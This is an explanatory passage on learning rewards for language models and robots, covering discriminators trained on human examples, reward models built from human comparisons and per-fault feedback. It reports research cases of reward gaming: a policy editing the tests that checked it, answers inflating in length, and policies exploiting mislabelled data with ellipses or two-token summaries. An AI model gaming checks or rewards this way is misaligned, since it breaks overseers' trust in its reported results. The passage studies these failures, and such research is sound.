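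4. The policy now writes differently, so the discriminator has to look for new differences.

Suppose a feature $z$ occurs in a share $\rho(z)$ of the human outputs and a share $\pi(z)$ of the policy's. The best possible discriminator gives it the score

$$D^*(z)=\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports a story-writing experiment that provides realistic numbers. About 10% of the human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than 50% of those from a policy trained only for a judge's approval. A discriminator that used only tone would give an ominous story 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and any other story 0.64, so training would make ominous stories rarer. If their share fell to 2%, the retrained discriminator would give them 0.83 and the others 0.48, and training would make them more common again. If their share matched the human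 10%, every story would score 0.5.

This reward can favour variety, unlike a fixed reward for single outputs, because an ominous story's score depends on how many the policy currently writes. The reward must be retrained for this to work. If the first set of scores were frozen, the policy would score higher by writing no ominous stories.

### Stories about photographs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *No Metrics Are Perfect*, compared a learned reward with rewards based on metrics. The task was to write a story about five photographs from an album, with roughly one sentence for each. They first trained a model by supervised learning on about 40,000 examples, then continued with reinforcement learning on either one of four metrics or the learned reward.

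| Reward | BLEU (up to four words) | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| BLEU | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| METEOR | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| CIDEr | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |
| Learned | 14.1 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.4 |

Training on METEOR raised the METEOR score from 34.8 to 40.2 but cut the CIDEr score from 8.7 to 1.2, and the model wrote nonsense such as "They were to be a of the". The model trained on ROUGE-L repeated "we the was a . and to the ." Both strings consist of very common words, much like the fragments in the summaries produced by the model that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L.

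Training on BLEU or CIDEr brought little improvement, and training on CIDEr even lowered the CIDEr score. The same photographs can inspire very different stories, so many sensible ones share few phrases of any length with the reference. One coherent, if dull, story about a restaurant meal scored zero on three-word sequences. When most outputs score close to zero, the scores give training little basis for favouring one output over another.

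The learned reward scores each sentence together with its photograph. A small neural network combines features of the image with features of two-, three- and four-word runs. Its training widens the gap between its average score for human stories and its average score for the policy's:

$$\max_\theta\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[R_\theta(W)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[R_\theta(W)]$$

Here $W$ is a story and $R_\theta$ is the learned reward. The policy in turn raises $R_\theta(W)-\log\pi(W)$, where $\pi(W)$ is the probability it gives the story. The second term favours stories that the policy rarely generates, which discourages it from producing only a few safe ones. Wang and colleagues also had to keep the reward within fixed bounds, because training became unstable otherwise.

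The resulting stories score almost the same on the metrics as those of the supervised model, but people could tell the difference. In a Turing test on 150 sets of photographs, five people each saw a human story and a machine story and guessed which one a person had written.

| Reward | Took the machine's story for human | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| BLEU | 23.4% | 8.7% |
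| CIDEr | 13.8% | 5.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 34.3% | 5.2% |
| Learned reward of Wang and colleagues | 38.4% | 7.4% |

Standard adversarial training also uses a discriminator but converts its output into a reward with a different formula. Its results were fairly close to the new method's, so most of the gain seems to come from learning the reward adversarially rather than from the choice of formula.

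The Turing test measures almost exactly what the reward was trained to detect, so direct comparisons of quality are stronger evidence. People preferred stories from the model trained with the learned reward to the supervised model's for relevance to the photographs (61.7% to 25.1%, the rest ties), expressiveness (66.1% to 18.8%) and concreteness (63.9% to 20.3%). The margins over standard adversarial training were smaller, at 52.9% to 35.8% for relevance. The four metrics showed the two collapses but not this improvement.

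### A dog's movements as a reward

Robotics offers a more direct comparison between a learned reward and a long hand-written one. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, trained simulated characters with a weighted sum of two rewards. A hand-designed task reward covers what the character should do, such as reaching a target, and a learned style reward covers how it should move. The discriminator, which they call an adversarial motion prior, looks at two successive moments of movement. It learns to output 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the character's own. For an output $D$, the style reward is

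$$r_{\text{style}}=\max\big[0,\;1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\big]$$

An output of 1 thus earns 1, an output of 0 earns 0.75, and an output of −1 earns nothing.

*Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a four-legged robot, using 4.5 seconds of recorded movement from a German Shepherd. It compares this approach with a hand-designed reward from earlier work that has 13 style terms, including penalties for high torque, abrupt changes of action and collisions, and a bonus for long steps. Each term has its own weight, ranging in size from 0.00000025 to 10.

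The table gives results in simulation. Energy cost is power divided by weight times speed, so lower is better.

| Style reward | Speed at a command of 0.4 m/s | Speed at a command of 1.6 m/s | Energy cost at 0.4 m/s | Energy cost at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 1.61 | 14.03 | 5.18 |
| 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Learned from the dog | 0.36 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.12 |

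The robot trained without a style reward is a clear example of partial optimisation. It followed speed commands very closely, but did so by vibrating its legs so violently that Escontrela and colleagues would not try the policy on a real robot.

The policy trained with the learned reward used the least energy at every speed tested, although the reward has no term for energy. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the policy picked up efficient habits that dogs had evolved. The policy also changed gait as it sped up, as animals do, and it worked on the real robot. However, the robot ran slightly slower than commanded, by 0.03 to 0.09 metres per second. A hand-written list of reward terms tuned specifically for energy might narrow the gap in energy use.

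People still designed much of this reward. They wrote the formula for following speed commands, set the weights (0.35 for the task and 0.65 for style) and chose the discriminator's inputs. The choice of inputs matters a lot. When Peng and colleagues left out velocities, a character that should have rolled along the ground was prone to hold one pose there instead, even though two successive poses should in principle reveal the velocity.

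The examples also limit what the policy can do. A character trained only on walking clips never learned to run, and it earned 0.46 of the possible task reward when it had to match a range of speeds. A character trained on clips of walking, jogging and running earned 0.90. Peng and colleagues warn that a policy given many kinds of movement may still imitate only a few of them.

When the task was to copy a single clip, an older hand-designed reward that compares poses with the recording moment by moment gave more accurate results than the learned reward on 18 of 20 movements. The learned reward is more useful when a character has to choose among many clips or do something that none of them shows.

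### Combining examples with a test of correctness

Damani and colleagues brought this division of labour to language models. Their reward is the discriminator's score if the output passes a check, and zero if it fails:

$$R(y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes}]\times D(\phi(y))$$

Here $\phi(y)$ is whatever part or description of the output the discriminator sees. They compared this with a reward for passing alone.

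In the first experiment, models repaired faulty programs, with human repairs as the examples. Both rewards raised the share of correct repairs, and the combined reward raised it from 50% to 65%. With the check alone, the model tended to rewrite the whole program despite instructions not to. Adding the discriminator made its changes about as small as a human programmer's.

For stories, the check was a judge that compared each story with a human-written one. The combined reward raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as measured by a different judge. The judge-only reward did slightly better, but about 30% of its stories were overwritten, compared with almost none under the other methods.

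The third experiment used a deliberately weak check. The model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, then return its solution with an unchanged file of tests. The check ran the returned tests, so the model could pass by editing them. When trained with the check alone, the model soon stopped doing arithmetic and rewrote the tests. The combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Cheating briefly became more common around step 30, then almost vanished, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

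With a KL penalty towards a model trained on the same examples instead of the discriminator, the model cheated more than 96% of the time at each strength tested, compared with 1% with the discriminator. The penalty adds up differences token by token, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, whereas the discriminator judges the whole answer.

In the number game, multiplying the two scores worked better than adding them, because a sum still rewarded the policy for cheating that the discriminator had detected. In program repair, adding them worked about as well as multiplying.

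When Damani and colleagues used the discriminator as the only reward, programs kept their human style but were no more often correct, so it could not replace the check. The size of a repair is easy to see in an example, but its correctness is only implicit. A reward learned from good summaries may likewise capture their tone sooner than their accuracy.

### What happens when the discriminator stops learning

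Retraining a discriminator takes extra computation, so a developer might prefer to train it once and freeze it. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested freezing with a discriminator simple enough to inspect. Its only inputs are eight features of an answer: its length, scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, and the proportions of several topics. The policy, a Qwen model with three billion parameters, had already undergone supervised training on the 4,000 example answers.

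With the discriminator frozen, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the examples averaged 532. The discriminator came to rate the policy's answers as more typical of the examples than the examples themselves. This happened because its coefficients gave longer answers higher scores, and nothing corrected this as answers grew. With regular retraining, average length stayed near 648 tokens. In comparisons by a judge, the retrained version beat the original model 85.8% of the time and the frozen version 58.1%.

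Removing length from the features worked nearly as well. Without it, the frozen discriminator reached 83.7% and the retrained one 84.6%. Retraining is therefore most useful when the discriminator's inputs include a feature that is easy to exploit, and designers may not know beforehand whether one is present.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same failure with a neural discriminator that reads whole answers. The examples came from a stronger model. When the discriminator was frozen, reward hacking began after about 300 steps, and answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator was trained alongside the model it scored.

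Wiliński and colleagues also compared learned weights with equal weights set by hand, which make the reward a plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The Qwen model trained with the plain average won 73.8% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 79.0% for supervised training alone and 85.8% for the learned reward. On a Gemma model with four billion parameters, the plain average did better than the learned reward, with win rates of 75.9% and 61.8%. Learning the weights from examples is therefore not reliably better than setting them by hand. The win rates come from a single judge, which may favour certain styles or lengths.

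Readable rewards of this kind narrow the gap between learned and hand-designed ones. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using a language model to search for program code that works as a reward for the demonstrated behaviour. People can read and test this code like any formula, though the experiments cover simulated movement, a simple grid world and phone apps, not prose. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward for reasoning steps from expert solutions and uses it to train a model, choose among finished answers and locate errors.

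Another way to prevent exploitation is never to let the policy explore. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, argue that exploring new texts helps little without a reward that can distinguish good texts from bad ones. They train a model by supervised learning and use its probabilities to estimate how likely a person would be to write each word. They then train further on the human texts alone, giving more weight to words that have high probability under both these estimates and the current policy. The estimates are reasonable for human texts but can be far too high for bad machine-written ones, so the method never applies them to the policy's own outputs.

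This raised BLEU for question writing from 14.2 to 16.1, and people preferred the results to those of supervised learning. The model had become more dependable but also less varied, and its perplexity on unseen human questions rose from 29 to 158, which means it gave far less probability to many questions people really ask. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) also takes a reward from a supervised model. It shows that, under standard assumptions, supervised learning implicitly learns a reward for every token. The paper then recovers this reward and uses it for reinforcement learning.

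### Faults and accidents in the examples

A reward learned from examples cannot distinguish their strengths from their faults. In the work of Wang and colleagues, male characters appeared 2.06 times as often as female ones in the training stories and 3.44 times as often in the generated stories. Parties, already the most common event, also made up a larger share of events in the generated stories. The learned reward may not be the only cause, because the model first had supervised training and later generated stories by searching for highly probable ones instead of drawing them at random. Such a search tends to favour whatever is most common.

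The discriminator may also learn what marks a text as human without learning what makes it good. If every human summary in the training set ends with the reporter's initials, a discriminator can perfectly separate human summaries from generated ones by checking for initials. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Training was steadier and reward was higher when they instead gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone.

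That remedy brings back the problem of the incomplete list, because someone has to decide what the descriptions cover. A discriminator that reads everything may rely on initials, but limiting it to chosen features may cause it to miss accuracy.

Training on examples can even make a better policy worse. Suppose 10% of the human summaries contain a factual error and the policy has cut its own rate to 1%. By the formula for the best discriminator, a summary with an error would score 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91, and one without would score 0.48. Training would then push the policy's error rate back up towards 10%. Real discriminators do not always have this effect. In the number game, 10% of the examples (which another model had written) contained cheating, yet the policy ended up cheating only about 1% of the time. Still, the method rewards resemblance, so a policy that matches its examples has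 nothing more to gain. A reward model trained on comparisons does not have this limit, since people can prefer a machine's summary to every human one.

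## Learning a reward from human comparisons

To collect comparisons, developers have a model write two or more summaries of an article and ask a person which is better. They then train a reward model on thousands of these choices so that it can score any summary, including ones nobody has judged.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on an assumption from Bradley and Terry, two statisticians writing in 1952. Each output $y$ has a hidden score $r(y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

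$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. In much the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. Its training lowers the loss

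$$-\log P(y_{\text{preferred}}\succ y_{\text{other}})$$

averaged over all the comparisons. If the model gives the preferred summary a lead of 1, the loss is 0.31. If it puts that summary 1 behind, the loss is 1.31. The push on the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice that people did not make, 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so surprising choices change the model most. When 73% of people prefer the first summary and 27% the second, the opposing pushes balance exactly at a lead of 1.

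Adding ten to every score would not change these predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Developers set it by convention, for example by making human-written summaries average zero.

### Weights that nobody wrote down

Suppose the hidden score is a weighted sum of accuracy, readability and length, with weights $w_a$, $w_r$ and $w_l$. In some pairs the two summaries differ only in that one has an extra point of accuracy, and people choose that one 88% of the time. In other pairs the extra point of accuracy costs a point of readability, and people choose the more accurate summary 73% of the time. Reversing the formula gives

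$$w_a=\log\frac{0.88}{0.12}\approx 2,\qquad w_a-w_r=\log\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx 1$$

so the weight on accuracy is 2 and the weight on readability is 1. Nobody had to choose these numbers or even think about them. They also make a prediction that fresh comparisons can test: people should split evenly between one extra point of accuracy and two extra points of readability.

If both summaries in every pair have the same length, the length term cancels and any value of $w_l$ fits the choices equally well. The comparisons then contain no information about how much people care about length. The policy can still vary length during training, and whatever value $w_l$ happens to have will influence the lengths it learns to produce.

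The formula also treats a preference as important when people consistently share it. Suppose two versions of a summary differ only by a typing error, and 95% of people pick the one without it. The error then lowers the reward by 3 points, more than losing a whole point of accuracy would, though most of those people might call the error trivial.

Real reward models take text as input and have no explicit weight for accuracy, but they have the same limits because they too learn only from how the paired outputs differ.

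### Training against the learned score

Once the reward model is trained, the policy trains on the reward model's score $r$ minus the usual KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. With a learned reward, the penalty is also meant to keep the policy's outputs similar to those that people compared, because the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores very different outputs.

Training makes the policy strongly favour outputs that people only mildly prefer. As in Lu and Jiang's formula for one training step, the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by an exponential factor, here $e^{r/\beta}$, and then rescales the results. Suppose two summaries start out equally likely and the first has a reward 0.1 higher, so that people would choose it about 52% of the time. With $\beta=0.05$, the value in the best-known summarisation experiment, the fully trained policy would write the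 first summary 7.4 times as often as the second, or 88% of the time if these were the only two options. Training amplifies small errors in the reward model in the same way.

### A backflip, specified two ways

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and agents to play Atari games. A person watched two one- or two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and picked the better one. The reward model scored each moment, and the total for each clip went into the Bradley–Terry formula. Meanwhile, the policy kept training, which supplied new clips to compare. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the plain formula treats choosing the worse clip as almost impossible when the other is much better.

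Christiano and colleagues trained policies for eight simulated robotics tasks on rewards learned from 700 human comparisons per task. These policies nearly matched ones trained on the true rewards. The researchers had first removed the usual penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints), because people watching a clip cannot see torque. A reward model can learn from comparisons only about qualities that the judges can perceive.

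The backflip had no existing reward. A one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work, reports that they also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. The formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a weighted sum of terms for height, joint movement and backward travel. It produced a backflip that the post calls "a lot less elegant". This is weak evidence about quality, because it is the researchers' opinion of two animations and they had also given the feedback. The difference in labour is clearer, because the hand-written version required someone to work out which measurements make up a good flip and how much each should count.

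The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

Scoring each moment separately can also fail, because some qualities depend on the whole sequence. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught the same kind of robot a double backflip from 300 comparisons, using a reward model whose scores depend on a whole sequence. A reward that scored moments one at a time failed because it could not count rotations. Repetition in a summary is a similar problem, since a sentence's only fault may be that it repeats an earlier one.

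### From ratings of news summaries to a reward

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, started from existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. Some of the summaries came from models that Paulus and colleagues had trained. Böhm and colleagues formed all ten possible pairs from each article's five summaries, treated the higher-rated summary in each pair as preferred, and trained a reward model on these preferences. The model reads the article and the summary and needs no reference text. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-L. Training on the ratings directly instead of on pairs gave 0.49.

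Böhm and colleagues then trained one summariser twice, first with its original ROUGE-based reward and later with the learned reward. The learned reward lowered the ROUGE-L score from 38.5 to 37.5 but raised the average human rating from 1.75 to 2.20 on a scale from 1 to 3. People rated the learned-reward summary higher for 75% of articles and the ROUGE-reward summary higher for 15%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison used only 20 articles and three raters. Part of the gain probably came from less repetition, since six of the 20 summaries contained redundant sentences under the ROUGE reward and two did under the learned reward.

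The researchers still used some hand-written rules. The summariser had to stop at 1.2 times the length of the reference summary, so the learned reward was never the only control on length. In a second system, which copied sentences from the article, the researchers added a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences. They chose this value by reading the results.

### 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries

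A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method on a much larger scale. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The researchers began with models trained on summaries written by the posters themselves, then alternated between collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model, ending with 64,832 comparisons. The summaries being compared came from many sources, including people and policies trained on earlier reward models.

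An earlier project had gone wrong because its paid labellers and its researchers had different ideas of quality. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

The labelling instructions in the appendices to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* list six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They give no weights and tell labellers that there are no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality against another. Labellers were to learn these trade-offs through practice. The researchers' weights thus passed to the labellers, and from them to the reward model, without anyone writing them down.

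In one comparison, labellers judged two summaries of a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first captured her general state but wrongly described her as doubting whether to try on dresses at all. The second was accurate but covered only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second, which corresponds to a reward lead of just 0.29 for coverage over accuracy. The researchers picked this example because it was hard. Most pairs in the training data had only one judgement, so a reward model has to learn the usual trade-off from thousands of different pairs.

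After the smaller policy, with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on human comparisons, people preferred its summaries to its human-written examples 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times its size, trained only by supervised learning, 43% of the time.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policies trained on comparisons scored higher than the supervised models on all four, with the largest gap in coverage. The larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries. Coverage, accuracy and coherence all improved even though none had its own reward, whereas readability fell sharply when Paulus and colleagues rewarded ROUGE-L.

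Brevity was not among the four ratings, and the policies wrote summaries close to the 48-token limit. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much length affected people's choices by predicting those choices from only which policy wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the lengths. This is the same calculation of weights as above, with length as one of the qualities. At equal length, people's preference for the trained policies over human summaries was about five percentage points lower, and they preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over the supervised model.

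### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues tested the reward model on edited summaries. When an edit swapped people's roles, so that the summary attributed an action to the wrong person, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Such a swap would barely change a word-overlap score. When labellers made small improvements to summaries, the reward model scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, and other people preferred it 84% of the time.

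The exception was length. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time (66% in the paper's appendix), compared with 76% for people. When an improvement made the summary longer, both preferred the improved version 89% of the time. The reward model had learned that longer summaries tend to be better and gave length too much weight.

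The researchers also compared ROUGE with the reward models under equal optimisation. For each post, they generated $N$ summaries with the small supervised model and selected the one that scored highest on the metric being tested, with $N$ as high as 2,048. This involves no training, so the training algorithm cannot bias the comparison. Only the metric's ranking of the summaries matters, so differences of scale have no effect. The KL divergence from the original model is $\log N-(N-1)/N$ for either metric, which is 3.2 for 64 summaries and 6.6 for 2,048. The quality of the summaries selected using ROUGE, as judged by people, peaked at a smaller $N$ and a substantially lower level than that of the summaries selected using the reward models.

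The next table may explain why. It gives the share of summary pairs on which labellers agreed with another labeller, with the larger reward model, with ROUGE, and with a rule that always picks the longer summary. The same model wrote both summaries in each pair.

| Model that wrote the pair | Another labeller | Reward model | ROUGE | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
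| Trained on comparisons | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |

ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences no better than the length rule on the supervised model's summaries, and no better than chance on the trained policy's. Part of the drop occurred because the trained policy's summaries are harder to tell apart, and labellers also agreed with one another less on them. But the reward model still did clearly better than chance on these summaries. A metric that works on a policy's current outputs may stop being useful once the policy improves.

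The reward model also becomes unreliable under heavy optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of it with weaker and weaker KL penalties. People liked the summaries more at first, then less as optimisation continued, while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final policies. Its summary of a post about a broken refrigerator included "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by triple question marks, swearing and a plea for help, and it summarised nearly every post this way. The summaries usually kept the gist of the post, so coverage suffered less than clarity or style.

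The whole project took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues did not have the resources to put the same effort into collecting excellent human summaries for supervised learning, so their results do not show whether comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than examples.

### One overall judgement or a label for each quality

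The score from a reward model trained on overall judgements does not show how the model weighs different qualities. If a policy starts to pad its answers, the score does not show whether the reward model favours length, favours coverage or no longer rewards relevance. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead asked people to mark specific faults and trained a separate reward model for each kind.

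Their policy answered questions from supplied passages in a paragraph or so. Workers marked three kinds of fault:

- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, which one reward model learned to detect in each part of a sentence;
- false or unsupported statements, which a second learned to detect in each sentence;
- missing information, which a third scored for the whole answer, using the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs where one answer lacked less than the other.

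During training, each score was applied at the end of the passage it covered, so a false second sentence lowered the reward for that sentence without affecting the reward for a good first sentence. The hand-set weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

For comparison, the same workers also gave overall preferences. Each task took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. In that time, a worker either marked the faults in one answer or compared all six pairs among four answers. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. Running three reward models added roughly 1% to training time and used some extra memory. Designing the feedback scheme is the larger burden, because someone has to choose the faults and decide whether to label phrases, sentences or whole answers, then do this again for each new task.

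Workers agreed with one another more on the specific faults than on overall preference, and the reward models showed the same pattern. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs and the overall preference model in 57.2%, though the two figures come from different sets of pairs. The second figure is low compared with that of Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, which agreed with labellers about 70% of the time on the supervised model's summaries but was trained on far more comparisons. Separate labels for each fault may therefore help most when there are few labels.

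Training on overall preferences greatly reduced factual errors, but people found more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence in the answers than before training. Training on the three separate scores reduced factual errors further without increasing those other faults. People judged answers from training on separate scores more complete than those from training on overall preferences in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest ties. They rated them higher in overall quality in 30.5% of comparisons and lower in 24.5%, but in a sample of 200 answers that is 61 against 49, which could easily be chance.

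Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time, which directly tests what is lost when the reward leaves out a quality. The scores below come from the reward models themselves, so they are less reliable than human ratings.

| Scores in the reward | Parts without relevance faults | Sentences without factual faults | Completeness | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 51% | 74% | 0.07 | 97 |
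| All three | 52% | 83% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 25% | 77% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without factual accuracy | 72% | 64% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 57% | 80% | 0.12 | 94 |

The policy copied long stretches of the passages when trained without the relevance score, and answered directly but made things up when trained without the factual score. In both cases, the quality left out of the reward ended up worse than before reward training. Omitting the completeness score did much less harm, since completeness still rose slightly.

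Separate scores also let a developer change the balance without collecting new labels. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 and kept the other weights fixed, answers shrank from 110 to 75 tokens and became more relevant, but less factual and less complete. With an overall preference model, the same change would require new comparisons from people told to value relevance more.

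These experiments changed both the number of scores and their position in the text. A smaller experiment by Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of position. A policy continued prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and an existing classifier rated the toxicity. One version of the policy received a single score at the end, and the other received a score after each sentence for the change in toxicity that sentence caused. These changes add up to the final score, apart from a constant, so both versions had the same total reward. Scoring each sentence reduced toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single score, and also produced more fluent text. Some of the benefit of detailed labels therefore probably comes from showing where a fault is rather than what kind of fault it is.

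### Four learned scores for one summary

Separate scores can come from an existing trained evaluator instead of new labels. *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2024) uses UniEval, which rates a summary's coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The paper compares several ways of using these four scores to train the model BART on summaries of US congressional bills.

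| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 |
| Sum of the four scores | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 |
| Lowest of the four scores | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 |
| Separate gradients, conflicts removed | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 |

Training on the simple sum of the four scores ruined fluency and even lowered the sum it was supposed to maximise, from 3.46 to 3.23. The weighting alone cannot explain that drop. One possible factor is that the sum is about four times as large, relative to the KL penalty, as any single score. When Ryu and colleagues instead added up four training losses, each with its own penalty, all four qualities improved.

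Rewarding only the lowest score also improved all four, because a policy earns no extra reward for improving a quality that is already strong. In a version with a smaller BART model, three experts read summaries of ten bills and preferred those from the last two methods in the table to those from supervised training. QuestEval, a held-out measure, checks whether questions have the same answers in a summary as in its article. On news articles, both methods raised UniEval's average but lowered QuestEval from 0.594 to about 0.555.

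Some researchers still use separate scores, as Ye and colleagues (2026) do for image captioning. Stiennon and colleagues instead trained on overall judgements, which can reflect qualities that nobody listed. They used ratings of coverage, accuracy and coherence only for evaluation, which would have shown a fall in any one of them.

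## How learned rewards also miss qualities

A reward model learns from certain people's judgements of a limited set of outputs, so its score is still a proxy for what people want. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, gave too much weight to length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs in use.

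*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes three causes of failure in learned rewards. People may consistently mislabel a group of examples. A feature may correlate with quality in the data without contributing to it. Or the policy may produce outputs unlike any in the data, so that the reward model has to extrapolate. In each case, the reward model can still perform very well on test examples from the same source as its training data.

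### Five hundred mislabelled Sudokus

To study labelling errors, Pang and colleagues needed a task where they could check every answer. They chose Sudoku, where a valid grid has nine rows of nine digits and no row, column or three-by-three box repeats a digit. They wrote each grid as a sequence of 81 digits. The policy received between 36 and 80 of them and had to write the rest. The experiment had three steps:

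1. The researchers assembled 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were really invalid, and these all ended in 7. No other grid in the data did. This imitates labellers who consistently misjudge one rare kind of text.
2. They trained a small classifier on these labels. It reached 99.3% accuracy on test grids from the same data, but it accepted all of another 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7.
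3. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's estimate that a grid was valid as the reward.

Fewer than 15% of the grids were valid at any point in training, and about 85% ended in 7. The average reward still rose above 0.8, which suggests that over 80% were valid. A model trained only by supervised learning on the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, completed 74.7% of grids correctly. Supervised learning reproduces an error about as often as it occurs in the data, here once in a thousand grids, whereas reinforcement learning makes the error more common for as long as it earns a high reward.

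The classifier's test accuracy could not reveal the problem. Only about one test grid in 2,000 would end in 7, and any such grid would have the same wrong label, so accepting it would count as correct.

### Ellipses and two-word summaries

Correct labels can also mislead a reward model. Pang and colleagues took English translations of Chinese texts in which experts had marked the errors, and trained a model to predict whether each token was free of errors. They then used its predictions as the reward for a translation policy. The experts had found no fault with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), and soon more than three-quarters of the policy's translations contained one. The policy's BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the supervised model.

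In another run, the policy favoured the word "conduct", and one translation described countries as "able to conduct the evidence" on the spread of a virus. In a third, "in accordance with" became common. Pang and colleagues suspect that if developers banned such words, the policy would find others, or a less noticeable pattern.

The reward model's scores are least reliable for outputs unlike its training data. In another Sudoku experiment, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in other digits.

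Pang and colleagues found the same weakness in a reward for summaries that each covered several articles and had to be faithful to all of them. They trained a classifier on human judgements of faithfulness, and the shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had at most two tokens, and a summary that short can hardly assert anything false. The reward also left out completeness, so adding short summaries to the training data would have fixed only part of the problem.

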